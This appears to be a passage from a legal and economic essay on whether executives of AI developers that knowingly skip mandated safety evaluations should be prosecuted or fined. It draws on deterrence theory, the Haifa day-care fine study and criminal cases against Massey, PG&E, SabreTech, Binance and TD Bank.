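| Case | Did it take a risk with people's lives? | Was it unfair to rivals? | Did it fail in a civic duty? | Did it leave the public ignorant? |
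|---|---|---|---|---|
| The untested model proves harmless | Yes, if there was reason for concern | Yes, if they complied | Yes | Yes, until someone tested it |
| The company ran a better test and published the results | No | Hardly | Arguably | No |
| The required test is obsolete | Not by skipping that test | Yes, if they complied | Doubtful | No |
| No other company breaks the rule | Yes, if there was reason for concern | Yes | Yes | About one model |
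| Every company breaks the rule | Yes, if there was reason for concern | No | Less clearly | About the whole industry |

If the model later proves harmless, the company was lucky, as the driver was when no car came round the corner. The Model Penal Code could still help the company, because it requires courts to dismiss a prosecution if the defendant's conduct "did not actually cause or threaten the harm" that the offence exists to prevent. The company would argue that a harmless model threatened nobody, and the prosecutor would reply that releasing a model with unknown risks was itself a threat. I expect the answer to depend on what the company knew on the day of release, since nobody had the later results then.

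A developer that breaks a safety rule is harder to condemn when it knows how to act safely without following it. Lee and Sarch imagine an experienced chemist called Rhea, who disposes of a hazardous waste product without the required permit because she dislikes paperwork. She has designed such processes many times, and her disposal is entirely safe and exceeds industry standards. She has still committed a crime, punishable under the American statute they cite by up to five years in prison and fines of up to $50,000 a day. Lee and Sarch doubt that she has done anything morally wrong.

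Rhea's case is persuasive because the reader knows she is right. An inspector doesn't know that, and would hear the same assurances from a confident but incompetent chemist. A developer that runs a better test can go further than Rhea and publish its method and results so that outsiders can repeat the work. Prosecuting it would then seem to achieve little. If it instead keeps everything secret and asks the public to trust it, it has endangered nobody, but it has still denied the public a way to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

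A legislature could let developers apply in advance to use a different test. Duff and Marshall consider a similar scheme, in which expert drivers could earn an exemption from the ordinary limits by passing an advanced test. They point out that the scheme would need rules of its own, so an expert who didn't apply would still be in breach. They also worry that if drivers had to bear the cost, the rich could buy their way out of the rules. Large AI developers can easily afford an application, so this worry matters less for them.

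Suppose the law requires an evaluation whose questions have leaked onto the internet, so that any new model may have memorised the answers. Running it would not protect anyone or give officials useful information. The civic duty that Duff and Marshall describe applies to well-designed regulations, and they leave open how far people must obey misguided ones. A developer that replaces the useless test with a sound one has a good defence, at least morally, but one that runs no test does not, because the official test's flaws do not excuse failing to test the model. In either case, the developer should tell the regulator before the release.

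A company that breaks the rule alone gains the largest unfair advantage, because every competitor bears a cost that it has avoided. If every company breaks the rule, none gains an advantage over the others, but the public is much worse off. Duff and Marshall discuss people who dump garbage in a river, where one person's garbage does no noticeable harm but everyone's together threatens people's health. Developers can't excuse themselves, as a dumper might, by saying that their own contribution is too small to matter, because a single dangerous model could be enough for an attack. They might more plausibly say that a rule nobody follows or enforces no longer expresses a common judgement. That would be a reason for officials to warn the whole industry before prosecuting anyone.

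### Which cases remain in dispute

Since reckless endangerment counts as an independent wrong, many breaches of safety rules could be crimes on either view. Both sides can support prosecuting the example company's executives if they thought there was a real chance the model could help someone make a pathogen, and released it untested to beat a competitor. This holds even though nobody lied and perhaps nobody was in danger. A small chance can be enough when the possible harm is mass death.

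Even if such a release deserves punishment, prosecutors may not have a suitable charge. Duff notes that English law has no general offence of endangering people without harming them, only offences for particular kinds of danger. A legislature might therefore need to create an offence for AI. Italy's 2025 AI law calls for one that requires actual danger.

The two sides can also agree that a civil penalty is enough for the company whose staff forgot the evaluation, and for the one that honestly relied on its two-day quiz, unless it knew it was taking a serious risk.

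Supporters and opponents of prosecution still disagree about an executive who knows the law requires a test but doesn't run it, and who sincerely believes the model is too weak to help anyone do harm. He isn't reckless, because he doesn't think he is taking a risk. Supporters will say he had no right to rely on his own confidence when the law required him to check. Opponents will say he deserves a heavy fine for his arrogance but not a criminal record. I think supporters have the better argument where the legislature chose the test and the possible harm is very great, but their argument is much weaker where the company could have deleted the requirement from its own framework the day before.

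There is also disagreement about breaches of the duties that make oversight possible. A developer might run every evaluation properly but openly refuse to show the auditor the results. It would not be reckless, because it would know that its model was safe, and it would not be deceiving anyone. Anyone who thinks a crime requires some wrong beyond breaking the rule would have to leave that developer to the civil courts, unless keeping the public ignorant counts as such a wrong.

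Some executives will know about the danger but leave no evidence that they knew. Both sides agree that these people deserve prosecution, but they disagree about whether a legislature may make them easier to convict by punishing anyone who knowingly breaks the rule, without requiring proof that the person knew of the danger. Such a law would also convict some people who saw no danger.

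## Whether fines are enough to deter a deliberate breach

Even if skipping a safety test is wrong enough to punish, a legislature still needs a reason to prefer prosecution to a fine. Supporters of prosecution usually give the practical reason that a rich company can pay the fine and break the rule anyway. Whether a fine deters such a company depends partly on whether the fine exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule.

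### When a fine outweighs the gain

The standard model comes from the American economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and money. On this view, criminals don't need unusual motives. They simply face different costs and benefits from other people. For a company that cares only about money, a fine deters a breach if:

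probability of punishment × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose, with invented figures, that the example company now has a turnover of $50 billion a year. Skipping its bioweapons evaluation would let it release a model a month earlier and earn an extra $50 million in profit.

| Fine | Total | Result if the company is certain to pay | Probability of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
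| Capped at $1 million | $1 million | It gains $49 million | No probability is enough |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | It gains $20 million | No probability is enough |
| 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | It loses $1.45 billion | Just over 3.3% |

The daily fine does not deter the breach because releasing early earns the company about $1.7 million a day. A fine of $2 million a day would deter it, and would also give the company a continuing reason to run the missing test, even if late. But if most of the advantage of launching first comes in the first week, even that fine would add up too slowly.

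The percentage fine works well against this company but badly against some others. A young developer might have annual revenue of only $600 million, although investors value it at many billions. A 3 per cent fine would be $18 million, less than the $50 million it would gain by skipping the test. Even the larger company would skip the test if launching first would bring it $5 billion in profit and it were certain to pay a $1.5 billion fine.

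Courts and regulators also rarely start at the maximum. If a first offender expected to pay a fifth of the maximum, the percentage fine would fall to $300 million. That would still deter the larger company if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than one in six.

### Why an open breach is cheaper to deter

The less likely offenders are to be caught, the larger the fine has to be to deter them. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives an example in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003). A firm with assets of $100,000 could prevent $25,000 of pollution damage by spending $10,000, and the state has only a 5% chance of tracing the pollution to the firm. Even if the state would take everything the firm owned, the expected penalty would be $5,000, which is less than the cost of prevention, so the firm pollutes. A fine of $500,000 would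 make the expected penalty equal to the damage, but the firm couldn't pay it. If the state were certain to catch the firm, a charge of $25,000 would be enough.

The example company resembles the second firm, because it has announced its own breach. Its punishment is not quite certain, since officials must still bring a case and win it. If the chance of punishment is 90%, any fine above about $56 million will deter the company. If it hid the breach and had only a 10% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. This is a good argument for civil penalties, because fines deter a company most easily when it breaks the rule without deceiving anyone, which is the case in dispute.

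Equal fines, however, would make it cheaper to hide a breach than to commit it openly. With a fine of $1.5 billion for both, an open breach would cost the company $1.35 billion on average and a hidden one only $150 million. If the law set the fine for an open breach at $100 million, its average cost would fall to $90 million, and the company would do better to breach openly than to hide it. It would do better still to run the test, because both averages exceed the $50 million gain.

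Shavell points out that just confiscating whatever the company gained barely deters anyone, even if punishment is certain. Suppose an act earns someone $1,000 and causes $1 million of harm. If a court estimates the gain at $950, the offender keeps $50 and has a reason to do it again. A month's head start in the AI industry is very hard to value. If officials put it at $45 million, the example company would keep $5 million, so the fine should be well above their best estimate.

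Large penalties can also discourage useful conduct. In another of Shavell's examples, a lost hiker doesn't enter an empty cabin to phone for help because he fears being punished for breaking in. This is a small problem if the law requires a specific test, since a company can avoid the fine by running it. But if the law requires "adequate" measures, a careful developer might hold back a useful model for months because it can't tell what a court will accept. The threat of prison would make this worse.

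### When money can't deter

Shavell (1985) argues in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that the state may need prison if the fine required to deter someone is more than that person can pay. This is most likely when the offender has few assets, a good chance of escaping punishment or a great deal to gain. A fine only moves money from the offender to the state, but a prison costs money to run, and the prisoner loses both work and liberty. The harm must therefore be likely and serious enough to justify imprisonment. The state should use fines as fully as it can before it adds prison.

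An AI catastrophe could easily cost more than a developer owns. Suppose an engineered pandemic would do $500 billion of damage, the company has assets of $100 billion, and skipping the evaluation adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of such a pandemic. The average harm from skipping is then $100 million, twice the $50 million the company gains. But if the company pays only after a disaster, it can lose no more than $100 billion, or $20 million on average, so it would still profit from skipping the evaluation.

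This shows that waiting for the disaster is a mistake, but it doesn't show that the state needs prison. A regulator can fine the company $100 million for the missing test at once, and the company can easily pay. Shavell makes the same point about dangerous acts in general, but adds that fining the act requires officials to estimate how likely it was to cause harm, which is difficult. Officials who only want to stop the company from skipping the test don't need that estimate, because they can set a fine that is clearly larger than what the company gains by skipping it.

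The size of the possible catastrophe makes any failure of deterrence much more harmful, but it is not by itself a reason for prison. Fines are likely to fail against a company that is weeks from bankruptcy, because it has nothing left to lose and may gamble on an early release. They may also fail against a company that believes the first developer to reach some level of capability will dominate the industry. Such a company might value a month's lead more than everything it now owns.

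Fines on a company can also fail to deter the people who make the decision. Suppose the chief executive owns 0.1% of the company's shares and will receive a $20 million bonus if the model launches this quarter. If the company is fined $1.5 billion, he loses about $1.5 million through his shares. He still gains about $18.5 million, and the other shareholders bear the rest of the fine.

Giorgos Tsetis, who invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI, calls fines on companies "just another line item" in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). He objects that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that put them at no personal risk. Tsetis calls for consequences for individuals who knowingly release seriously dangerous systems, but leaves open whether these should be civil or criminal.

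Civil penalties could provide much of the deterrence. A court could fine the chief executive $25 million or make him return his bonus. But the legislature would have to stop the company or an insurer from paying on his behalf, and he might have spent or hidden the money. Prison avoids both problems, because nobody else can serve his sentence and it doesn't depend on his having money left. A founder whose shares could rise by several billion dollars is harder to deter with a fine than a salaried manager, but is also rich enough to pay a very large one.

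If a legislature does use prison, long sentences may not be the best way to deter executives. Shavell suggests that the humiliation of going to prison at all may be worse than any later part of the sentence. He gives the example of someone for whom the first year is twice as bad as the second. If the first year counts as 100 and the second as 50, an even chance of a two-year sentence counts as 75, less than a guaranteed one-year sentence. A sentence of a few months that prosecutors regularly seek might therefore deter executives more than a ten-year maximum that nobody expects a judge to impose.

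Shavell (1987) shows in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that if courts knew everything, they could threaten prison only where the threat would work, and nobody would have to be imprisoned. But real courts make mistakes, and some people will break the law whatever the penalty. The legislature has to count imprisoning them among the policy's drawbacks.

### A price or a prohibition

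A company that openly skips a test and pays the fine may feel that it owes nothing more, because it has paid what the law required. Whether it is right depends on the purpose of the fine.

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay to do something the law allows, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something it forbids. A parking meter charges a price, whereas a ticket for blocking a fire hydrant is a sanction. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a summary of Cooter's ideas, explains that a sanction, unlike a price, makes a person's costs jump suddenly when they break the rule. Most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so the exact penalty may matter less than choosing the right standard.

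Cooter thought officials should use prices when they can measure the harm people do, and sanctions when they can't but know how people ought to behave. A required evaluation fits the second case, because nobody can say how many dollars of harm an untested model will cause on average, but a legislature can reasonably decide that a developer should test it first.

A civil penalty can prohibit conduct if it is large enough, even though it doesn't condemn the offender as a conviction does. Coffee, who wanted to keep civil and criminal law distinct, wrote that civil law prices conduct and criminal law prohibits it. This suggests that a legislature that means to forbid the release of untested models should make it a crime. But a criminal fine of $1 million would look very much like a fee for a month's head start, while a civil fine of $1.5 billion clearly would not.

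Critics can still object to letting a company choose between complying and paying a fine. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) distinguished rights that others may take by paying an officially set price from rights they may take only with the owner's consent. If thieves only had to pay the market value of what they stole, anyone could buy another person's belongings without that person's consent. Criminal punishment helps to prevent this. By the same reasoning, a company that can skip a safety test for a fixed sum can buy its way out of protecting the public without the public's consent.

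A company's willingness to pay a fine doesn't show that its early release was probably worth more than the harm it risked. An economist might argue that it does, but Shavell calls this way of thinking about penalties misleading, because the state misses many offenders and can't collect more than they own, so they often pay too little. He allows an exception if punishment is certain and the charge equals the harm, because paying it is then like buying something in a market. An open breach may come close to making punishment certain, but the charge can't be matched to the harm while nobody knows how dangerous the model is.

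### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence that people may treat a fine as a price comes from Israeli day-care centres. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any children whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four charged no fine. The six centres dropped the fine after week 16.

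| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. In the first explanation Gneezy and Rustichini develop, the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. The parents' contract had not mentioned lateness, so they may have worried that a centre would do something drastic, such as expelling a child, if they were late too often. Once the centre announced a small fine, they had reason to believe that the fine was the worst that could happen, and they kept believing this after it was removed. Many people instead conclude that the parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned her time into something they could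 buy.

This explanation is the more useful one for AI law. A company also learns from a statute with a $1 million cap the worst penalty it can face, which might reassure it if it had feared something unpredictable. A legislature could preserve some of that fear by giving the regulator powers beyond fines.

Gneezy and Rustichini's daycare experiment is weak evidence that large fines would fail against AI companies. The fine for late parents was ten shekels, which was less than a babysitter earned in an hour, while a parking ticket cost 75. Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine would probably have stopped every parent from coming late. A developer's board also already weighs costs against profits, so it may feel less guilt than parents do for a fine to displace, although its safety staff may feel a lot.

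Better-designed fines have reduced rule-breaking. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, examined Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began to fine late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late collections fell from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and explained that lateness was unfair to the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. All the centres adopted the scheme together, so there was no comparison group, and nobody can tell which feature caused the fall.

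For *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and the researchers did not find the change in moral attitudes that the popular explanation predicts. People may not behave as they say they would, but the survey is another reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

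### What the research on companies shows

Studies of businesses are more relevant but give less clear answers. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affect companies and their managers. It sorted the results into 40 categories by type of intervention and study method, 19 of which had enough data to calculate an average effect. Most of these averages pointed towards deterrence, but few were statistically significant, and in some categories offending seemed to increase. Results for punitive sanctions, on which there was more evidence than on changes in the law, followed the same pattern.

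The quality of the research makes it hard to draw conclusions. Less rigorous studies were more likely to find that an intervention worked, and older studies found larger effects than newer ones. Simpson and colleagues also used "corporate crime" to cover everything from bribery to civil and administrative violations, such as failing to send a regulator a report. A weak average effect across such different offences does not show that a $1.5 billion fine would fail to deter a company from skipping a test.

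*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies by some of the same researchers, found better evidence for combining methods. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single method that significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations reduced offending consistently among both companies and individuals. The researchers recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education, as part of a mixture of measures.

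None of this settles whether prosecution deters companies better than civil fines. Simpson and colleagues wrote in their 2014 review that researchers had learned relatively little about whether criminal prosecution deters corporate crime. In *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (2013), Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues had noted a particular lack of research comparing punitive approaches with self-regulation. The ideal study would compare companies that faced prosecution for one kind of breach with similar companies that faced an equally large civil fine for the same kind of breach. Without such studies, both sides rely mostly on theory and surveys of managers.

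*General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) reports a survey on whether companies notice when the government punishes someone else. The researchers chose eight pollution cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had publicised. In one, a vice-president at a Denver electroplating firm received a 12-month sentence after the firm ignored 56 warnings over ten years and let metals run into the sewers. The researchers then telephoned 233 facilities in the same industries and states as the eight offenders.

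Only 42% of the people interviewed recognised the case from their own industry. While 89% could remember a company being fined, only 31% could remember anyone going to prison. When the researchers described the offence in the local case, most respondents who guessed the fine guessed far too low. About half thought an owner or operator caught committing such an offence had at most a 10% chance of going to prison.

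Companies don't calculate the way Becker's model assumes. Yet respondents at 63% of the facilities said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act, for example by reviewing their environmental programmes or buying new equipment. Facilities that expected larger fines were no more likely to have acted. Fear that penalties might close a plant was linked to action, although that result depended heavily on the electroplating firms. Thornton and colleagues concluded that most firms already meant to comply, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that competitors who cheated would be punished.

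This evidence gives some support to punishing companies even if they ignore the exact size of the fine. A developer that spends six weeks on an evaluation will want to see a competitor punished for skipping it. But the evidence comes mostly from small firms describing their own behaviour. A frontier AI company with a large legal department would know the exact maximum fine, so it may fit Becker's model much better than an electroplater does.

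Other studies of environmental managers disagree about how much the size of a fine matters. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* presented managers with hypothetical choices under the Clean Water Act and found that they responded equally to larger fines and to more likely ones. Becker had reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment matters more. In *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004), interviews with managers of electroplating and chemical plants suggested that the overall effect of years of inspection and enforcement was by far the more important influence. AI regulators have no such history yet, so even a large maximum fine may not seem like a real threat until they have fined somebody.

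### Stopping the model

Fines and prison both work by threatening people, but the state can also prevent the conduct directly. Shavell (2003), in *The General Structure of Legal Intervention and Its Optimality*, treats the choice between threats and prevention as one of the basic choices in designing a law. Prevention is attractive when a safety test is missing, because the public wants the test done more than it wants the company's money.

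An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge could order the example company to withdraw its model until it has run the evaluation. If the company refused, an American court could hold it in contempt, fine it for every day of delay, and in some cases jail a responsible executive until the company obeyed. So even a purely civil system can lead to jail, but only for someone who has defied a judge. The main drawback is that people are already using the model while officials learn about the release, prepare a case and persuade a court.

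A deployment ban can work faster. The legislature could forbid developers to offer a model until they file its evaluation results, and let the regulator suspend any model released without them. If the new model would bring in half of the company's $50 billion turnover, each day offline would cost the company about $68 million in revenue, and it would also lose its head start. Officials wouldn't have to estimate the company's profit or the harm it risked, because the penalty would grow with the value of the product.

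The ban would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. If hospitals had started to rely on the model, a six-week suspension might do more harm than skipping the test, especially if the model then passed. The regulator could start with a narrower order, for example to block questions about dangerous biology until the evaluation was complete. That would work only if the blocks were hard to evade.

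Taking away a company's licence is more drastic, and it requires a licensing system, which none of the four AI laws has created. The survey by Thornton and colleagues found a link between fear of closure and action, which suggests that the threat of losing a licence might get managers' attention. But officials may be reluctant to close a company that millions of people use, and its executives will know that, so a smaller threat could be more believable. The regulator might require the company to get its approval for each release over the next two years, or a court might bar the chief executive from running an AI developer for five years. A ban would fall on the person who made the decision and deny him much of what he hoped to gain, without sending him to prison.

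A court order cannot recall a model once the company has published its weights, so the law has to deter the release in advance. A fine may not do that if the company is nearly bankrupt or the executive expects to gain more than any court could collect. The threat of prison adds the most to civil penalties in these cases.

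## Prosecutions for knowing breach in other dangerous industries

American prosecutors can already seek prison sentences for people who knowingly break safety rules in coal mines and nuclear plants, and for bankers who knowingly fail to guard against money laundering. None of these offences requires proof of deception. Prosecutors have often charged deception as well, and some juries have convicted on one kind of charge and acquitted on the other.

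### Don Blankenship and the Upper Big Branch mine

On 5 April 2010, an accident at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey Energy owned the mine, and Don Blankenship was the company's chairman and chief executive. Federal rules required Massey to ventilate the mine, support its roof and walls, and control explosive coal dust. In 2009, inspectors identified 549 violations there, according to *US v. Donald Blankenship* (2017), in which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction.

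Blankenship received daily reports of the violations. A senior safety official at Massey warned him that the attitude at many of its mines was "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines". Blankenship told the manager of Upper Big Branch that paying fines cost the company less than obeying the safety laws. He had the manager reopen a section that lacked a legal airway, and told supervisors to "run coal" instead of building ventilation systems. Massey cut staff at the mine less than two months before the disaster, although employees had told Blankenship that understaffing was a key cause of the violations.

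Prosecutors accused Blankenship of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards, conspiring to defraud the safety regulator, lying to the Securities and Exchange Commission about Massey's safety record, and securities fraud. The jury convicted him only of conspiring to violate the safety standards. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the maximum for that offence.

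Blankenship would have gone free if deception had been the only crime, so his case is the best American precedent for people who want to prosecute knowing breaches. However, miners testified about organised efforts to obstruct inspectors, according to the Justice Department's *Blankenship sentenced to a year in Federal prison*, so the case isn't a pure example of open defiance. Nobody knows whether the same jury would have convicted an executive whose company had hidden nothing.

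The law also treated the breach as only a misdemeanour. David Hughart, another former Massey executive, received 42 months in prison after pleading guilty to conspiring to impede inspectors and violate safety laws, according to the ABA Journal's *CEO convicted of misdemeanor in rare safety prosecution after coal mine explosion*. The CEO served a shorter sentence than Hughart, largely because the jury had rejected the more serious charges against him.

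On appeal, Blankenship argued that the trial judge had misdefined "willfully". The judge had told the jury it could convict him if he knew a required act was not being done and let the omission continue, did something he knew would violate a standard, knowingly failed to do what was necessary to comply, or acted with reckless disregard for whether a violation would follow. Blankenship objected most strongly to the part about recklessness. He said that *Bryan*, the case of the unlicensed gun dealer, required proof that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

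The Fourth Circuit replied that *Bryan* gave only the general meaning of "willfully," which varies with context. The court had already ruled that a gun dealer who keeps making the same errors after repeated official warnings acts willfully, because he evidently doesn't care what the law requires. It also relied on the history of the mining statute. In 1974, another appeals court read "willfully" in the previous mining law to include reckless disregard, and Congress used the same word when it replaced that law in 1977. A Senate committee complained at the time that mine operators still found it cheaper to pay small civil penalties than to make their mines safe.

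On this reading, an executive can commit a willful violation by closing his eyes to a rule he should have known about. Suppose the example company's safety staff had repeatedly told the chief executive that teams were skipping tests, and he never asked whether anyone had run the bioweapons evaluation. A jury could convict him under the Blankenship standard, but not under the stricter one the Supreme Court applied to tax crimes in *Cheek*. A legislature that wants to punish only deliberate breaches should therefore define "willfully" in the statute instead of leaving it to the courts.

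Coal industry associations objected that the ruling would turn ordinary budget decisions into crimes, since no mine can avoid every violation. The judges answered that Congress had meant to punish operators who put production ahead of safety because fines were cheap. They compared such an operator to a driver who knows his brakes don't work and is guilty even if he hopes to hurt nobody. They also reasoned that officers who face no personal liability will treat a fine as a "license fee". This is the main practical argument for prosecuting AI executives, but the judges took it from earlier cases, congressional reports and legal scholarship, including an article by Coffee, and had no evidence that prosecuting executives makes mines safer.

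The case also gives some support to the fear that officials will prosecute companies they dislike. Prosecutors had improperly withheld internal emails and other documents, some of which showed hostility to Massey and Blankenship among the regulator's staff. The appeals court still left the conviction in place because it saw no reasonable probability that the documents would have changed the verdict, according to Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021).

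### Pacific Gas and Electric's missing records

A gas pipeline owned by the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, on 9 September 2010, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The duties PG&E had broken were closer to an AI developer's than Massey's were, because they mostly concerned finding out about danger. Federal pipeline rules required the company to keep proper records, identify threats to its pipelines and assess the pipelines at risk.

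PG&E knew its records for larger pipelines were inaccurate or incomplete and did not fix them, according to the Justice Department's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding*. It also failed to treat threatened pipelines as high risk after their pressure rose too high. In 2016, a jury convicted the company of five willful violations of the pipeline safety law and acquitted it of six others.

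The jury also convicted PG&E of obstructing the federal investigation into the explosion. The company had given investigators a policy under which it did not treat many of its oldest pipelines in residential areas as high risk. It then tried to withdraw the document, claiming it was an unapproved draft sent by mistake. In fact, PG&E had followed the policy from 2009 until April 2011.

Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) explains that the pipeline charges required proof of a "knowing and willful" violation. They did not require proof of deception or harm. The judge strictly limited evidence about the explosion, KQED (2016) reported. At first, jurors heard about leaks and pressure spikes without being told that these occurred on the pipeline that later exploded. In mid-July, the judge let witnesses discuss the explosion. The jury still had to decide what the company knew about its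 records and risk assessments, not whether better ones would have saved anyone.

According to Courthouse News, PG&E argued that the rules weren't completely clear and gave its engineers leeway. An AI developer accused of inadequate testing would make much the same argument. The jury evidently did not think this excused every violation, but it acquitted PG&E on six counts, so the case doesn't show that juries will always reject such a defence.

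The PG&E case shows how small a criminal fine can be relative to a large company's revenue. The judge imposed the maximum fine of $500,000 for each count, or $3 million in all. PG&E's revenue was roughly $17 billion a year, so the fine equalled about an hour and a half of revenue. Federal prosecutors had originally sought $562 million, according to KQED, and had planned a second phase of the trial to set a fine based on how much the company had saved by cutting corners. Courthouse News reported that California's utilities regulator had already fined PG&E $1.6 billion over the explosion, a civil penalty more than 500 times the criminal fine.

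The conviction did allow the judge to impose other punishments. He placed PG&E on probation for five years under an outside monitor, according to the Justice Department's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*. He also ordered 10,000 hours of community service, including 2,000 by high-level employees. PG&E had to spend up to $3 million, the same amount as its fine, on newspaper and television advertisements about its crimes.

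PG&E was still on probation in 2018 when one of its power lines started a wildfire, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the fire. The compliance programme was mainly about gas pipelines, so the fire doesn't prove that the programme failed, but it shows that a conviction for one kind of breach may do little to make the rest of a company safer.

### SabreTech and the oxygen generators

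ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire shortly after leaving Miami on 11 May 1996 and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. It was carrying boxes of old oxygen generators, which feed passengers' emergency masks and produce great heat when triggered. SabreTech, a repair company, had taken them out of other ValuJet aircraft. Its mechanics had no safety caps for shipping the generators, so they wrapped the cords around the firing pins and taped them down. Weeks later, a clerk packed the generators in bubble wrap, and the shipping ticket listed "Oxy Canisters Empty".

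Prosecutors charged SabreTech with making false statements on maintenance records, willfully and recklessly breaking rules on transporting hazardous materials, willfully failing to train its staff, and sabotaging an aircraft. They also charged three employees, one of whom fled before the trial. The jury convicted none of the employees. It acquitted the company of falsifying records, sabotage and willfully breaking the transport rules, but convicted it of eight reckless violations and of willfully failing to train its staff.

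In *United States of America v. SabreTech, Inc* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the eight convictions for recklessly breaking rules on hazardous cargo. Aviation law made it a crime to recklessly break such rules only if they were issued under the same part of that law. The government had issued these rules under a separate act, which punished only willful violations. An AI law could fail in the same way if it criminalized breaking rules "issued under this act" and the regulator then issued its testing rules under an older act.

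The appeals court upheld SabreTech's conviction for failing to train staff. The company had a manual on handling hazardous materials, so the jury could infer that it knew the rules and knew it had to teach them to its workers. Several employees testified that they had received no such training.

This conviction closely matches the example company's situation. A business knew that the law required a precaution and did not take it, and prosecutors did not need to prove that it had lied or that training would have saved the aircraft. But the same judges wrote that SabreTech's staff had "committed mistakes, but they did not commit crimes". They seem to have meant the mechanics and the clerk, who handled the generators badly, rather than the company that never trained them to do it properly. An AI law could similarly distinguish an engineer who makes mistakes in an evaluation from a company that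 never runs one.

The punishment achieved little, because neither SabreTech nor its managers had much left to fear from a fine. After the appeal, a judge fined the company $500,000, but it was already defunct, according to AccessWDUN's *Repair company's lack of hazmat training fined $500,000* (2002). More than six years had passed since the crash.

### Binance, TD Bank and the duty to watch for criminals

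The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks and some other financial businesses to maintain a programme against money laundering, which usually means checking customers' identities, monitoring transactions and reporting suspicious ones. Willfully failing to maintain the programme is a federal crime, and prosecutors don't have to prove fraud or that anybody laundered money.

The duty resembles an AI developer's in two ways. The business designs much of the programme itself, just as a developer writes its own safety framework, and the programme is meant to stop strangers from using the product to do harm.

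Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, failing to register as a money transmitting business, and breaking sanctions law. For years, customers could open an account and trade with only an email address. One compliance employee joked that Binance needed a banner inviting people who found it too hard to launder drug money elsewhere. The exchange never filed a suspicious activity report with the US government, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023).

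Changpeng Zhao, the founder and chief executive of Binance, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. He admitted knowing that the law required one and that identity checks would drive some customers away. He had told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", which is the same policy a developer follows when it releases a model first and tests it later.

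Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion, about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion in profit it had made from American users. By the reasoning of economists who study deterrence, a company that expected to pay that much would have complied unless it thought it had more than about a 60% chance of escaping punishment. Prosecutors thus obtained the kind of penalty that opponents of criminal liability want from civil law, and they also convicted Zhao, who made the decision. He paid a $50 million fine, and in April 2024 a judge sentenced him to four months in prison, according to TheWrap's *President Trump Pardons Binance Co-Founder Changpeng Zhao*.

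Neither Zhao's offence nor the company's failure to maintain a programme involves deception, but Binance had also engaged in a lot of deception. The exchange announced in 2019 that it would block American customers, then helped its most valuable ones to stay. Employees called some of them and encouraged them to supply information suggesting that they were outside the United States. Zhao joined a plan to help such customers open new accounts through offshore companies. His case shows that prosecutors can charge the breach alone, but not that they would have brought the case if Binance had told the government openly what it was doing.

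TD Bank's failures were less hidden from the authorities. Between 2014 and 2022, federal regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its transaction monitoring, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank barely changed its monitoring. Senior executives had ruled that the bank's budget must not increase from year to year, even as its profits and risks grew. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

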